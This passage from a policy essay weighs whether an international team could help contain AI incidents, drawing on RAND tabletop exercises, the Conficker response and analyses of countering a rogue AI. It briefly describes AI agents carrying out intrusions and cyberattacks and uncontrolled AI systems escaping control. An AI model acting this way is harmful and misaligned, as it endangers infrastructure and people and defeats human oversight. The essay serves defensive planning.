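A team could also help prepare for fast incidents. Gruetzemacher wants governments to agree in advance on how to disconnect infrastructure across borders, and thinks circuit breakers are politically easy to introduce now. Two countries that share a grid could agree on the settings without help, but somebody would have to bring together the operators of software that runs in fifty countries. Gruetzemacher's rule that a failed circuit breaker should leave the system disconnected needs care, because it suits a trading program but not a hospital ventilator.

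A coordination team would have the best chance of helping in an incident that lasts weeks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* places isolated incidents at Level 2 of its warning scale, consistent patterns across different uses at Level 3 and a fundamental failure of control at Level 5. On this view, serious loss of control would usually give some warning. Recognising a move from Level 2 to Level 3 requires comparing incidents at different organisations, which a coordination team could do but most victims couldn't.

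Even a slow incident has fast phases. Most of what the agents tried at Hugging Face failed, but the company warned, according to Fortune, that such agents replace failed approaches faster than earlier attackers could. A warning issued between fast phases might protect the next victim even if it comes too late for the current one.

The Hugging Face breach is better evidence for coordination than for an *international* team, since the developer and the victim were both based in the United States. The Conficker worm is a stronger precedent for an international team. It appeared in November 2008, infected millions of computers and took its instructions from constantly changing web addresses. In February 2009, Microsoft and others announced a joint group to block those addresses. A new version was due to start using addresses in more than 100 national and other internet domains on 1 April, and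 the group persuaded the registries that managed those domains to help. The group largely kept the worm's creators from using the network of infected computers, although millions of machines stayed infected.

Supporters can argue that a standing team would have saved some of the three months before the group formed. Opponents can reply that companies, researchers and registries did all this without the UN. Both points are fair, but the registries had little to lose by blocking meaningless web addresses. An AI company asked to open its records would have more reason to refuse.

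Models that anyone can download present a different problem, because the window for misuse may never close. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three RAND exercises that tested this with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals used a fictional model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks. The state had funded FlowGPT's developer, so officials were reluctant to act against the company but had some influence over it. In the second round, a rival model appeared that was equally capable, had few safeguards and was free to download, and the officials' influence over FlowGPT's developer was useless against it.

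With such a model, containment means defending against attacks. A coordination team could circulate signs of an attack and help countries decide which weaknesses to fix first. It could also ask websites to stop offering the model, which would slow new users but not affect existing copies. Removal would also make the model harder for defenders to get. Hugging Face, for example, investigated its own breach with a model that anyone can download.

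This work could go on for years. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, warns that damaging AI incidents may become persistent and argues for resilience. An emergency team would be the wrong organisation to manage a permanent problem, but it could handle the first few weeks of an incident and then pass the case to national cybersecurity agencies, so that its duty officers are free for the next one.

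### When acting makes things worse

Shutting down a system to contain an incident can do more harm than the incident itself. In May 2021 criminals attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline as a precaution, and petrol stations ran out of fuel during the five days before it restarted. An international case could be worse, because the people who order a shutdown may not know who depends on the machines. For example, a data centre in Ireland might host the appointment system of a hospital in Ghana. If there were time, a coordination team could ask other countries what they run there before anyone cuts the power.

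Gruetzemacher proposes that responders use a measure only when the incident threatens roughly as much damage as the measure would cause. That is sensible if they are sure the incident is real, but the possibility of a false alarm raises the threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that a team receives 500 alerts a year, of which five are emergencies. If the team identifies all five but wrongly flags 5% of the other 495, it will declare about 30 emergencies, and only one in six will be real. A shutdown would then make sense only if, in a real emergency, it prevented at least six times as much harm as it caused. This adds to the case for starting with reversible steps, and the team should make a second check before recommending an irreversible one.

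False alarms also take time to correct. In January 2018 Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly warned residents of an incoming missile and took 38 minutes to send a correction. A UN team would have to correct a false alarm through dozens of governments, some of which might already have shut down networks or accused a neighbour.

The most extreme measures show how dangerous it would be for one country to act alone. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three: shutting down the internet worldwide, releasing specialised AI programs to fight the rogue system, and exploding nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics on the ground. It might take about 150 explosions to strongly affect just 10% of the world's land. Other nuclear powers could mistake them for the start of a nuclear war, and a nuclear power is unlikely to leave the job of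 warning them to a UN duty officer. Vermeer doubts that any of the three options would work reliably and wants governments to plan together beforehand. However, the analysis deliberately leaves out more local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, so it doesn't show that ordinary containment would fail.

Acting against the wrong party is a more likely danger. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times in 2025, in which a simulated cyberattack of unknown origin killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The players wanted incompatible responses depending on who was responsible. They would prepare for conflict around Taiwan if China had done it, but would need China's help to lock down networks if the attacker was an uncontrolled AI system. In the scenario, AI agents were confirmed to be responsible a week later.

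A coordination team could help by comparing reports from several countries. For example, evidence that China was suffering the same attack would make a deliberate Chinese operation less likely. The draft mandate bans the team from assigning blame, but the team could still share the evidence and let governments draw their own conclusions. However, the players in all four sessions asked for a back channel to China, and American officials would probably trust that more than a UN summary.

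Warnings can also help attackers. Microsoft gives security companies details of flaws in its software shortly before it publishes the fixes. After hackers exploited flaws in its SharePoint software in July 2025, Microsoft examined whether one of those companies had leaked the details, and it later stopped sending sample attack code to some Chinese firms. The officials in the European exercises had to choose between warning a few trusted allies and warning many countries, possibly including adversaries. They found specific, practical advice for the most exposed organisations more useful than a broad warning or silence. The team might, for example, tell a hospital which connection to close without explaining how an attacker could use it.

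### Exercises and data that could settle the question

The RAND exercises are clearer evidence for preparing in advance than for a UN team. Officials in the European exercises lost time debating whether they faced a national crisis, and found international negotiations too slow once the crisis had begun. In the American sessions, only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and the designers had written the global spread of AI agents into the scenario. RAND did not test in either series whether a coordination team would have changed the outcome.

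A better exercise would run the same scenario with some groups that have a coordination team and others that have only direct lines between governments. Smith and colleagues already plan to give some future players extra capabilities, such as rapid attribution, and organisers could test the team in the same way. Each group would face a ten-minute failure, a three-week intrusion and a downloadable model, with the clock running in real time for the first few hours. Observers would record when the players disconnected the last harmful server, how many further victims they warned in time, and how many healthy services they shut down by mistake. The scenario should include several countries with few AI experts, because an exercise with only American or German players would leave out the people the team is supposed to help.

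Data from real incidents would be more convincing, but little of it exists. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) described international reporting on how people misuse AI as lagging behind work on what the technology can do. Its INTAiC project planned a first map of real misuse by November 2026. To judge a coordination team, investigators would also need to know when each incident began, when anyone first noticed it, when the first outsider heard about it, and when the harm stopped. They should also record who held the missing information, and in which country.

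If most windows are shorter than four hours, governments should spend the money on circuit breakers and manual controls. If the windows are longer but the missing information is usually in the victim's own country, better national reporting would do more good. The case for an international team would be strong if people in one country often held information for days while people in another could still have used it. The Medicare intrusion is the closest known case, because OpenAI knew about it for a month before telling Australia. It isn't yet clear whether telling Australia sooner would have prevented any harm.
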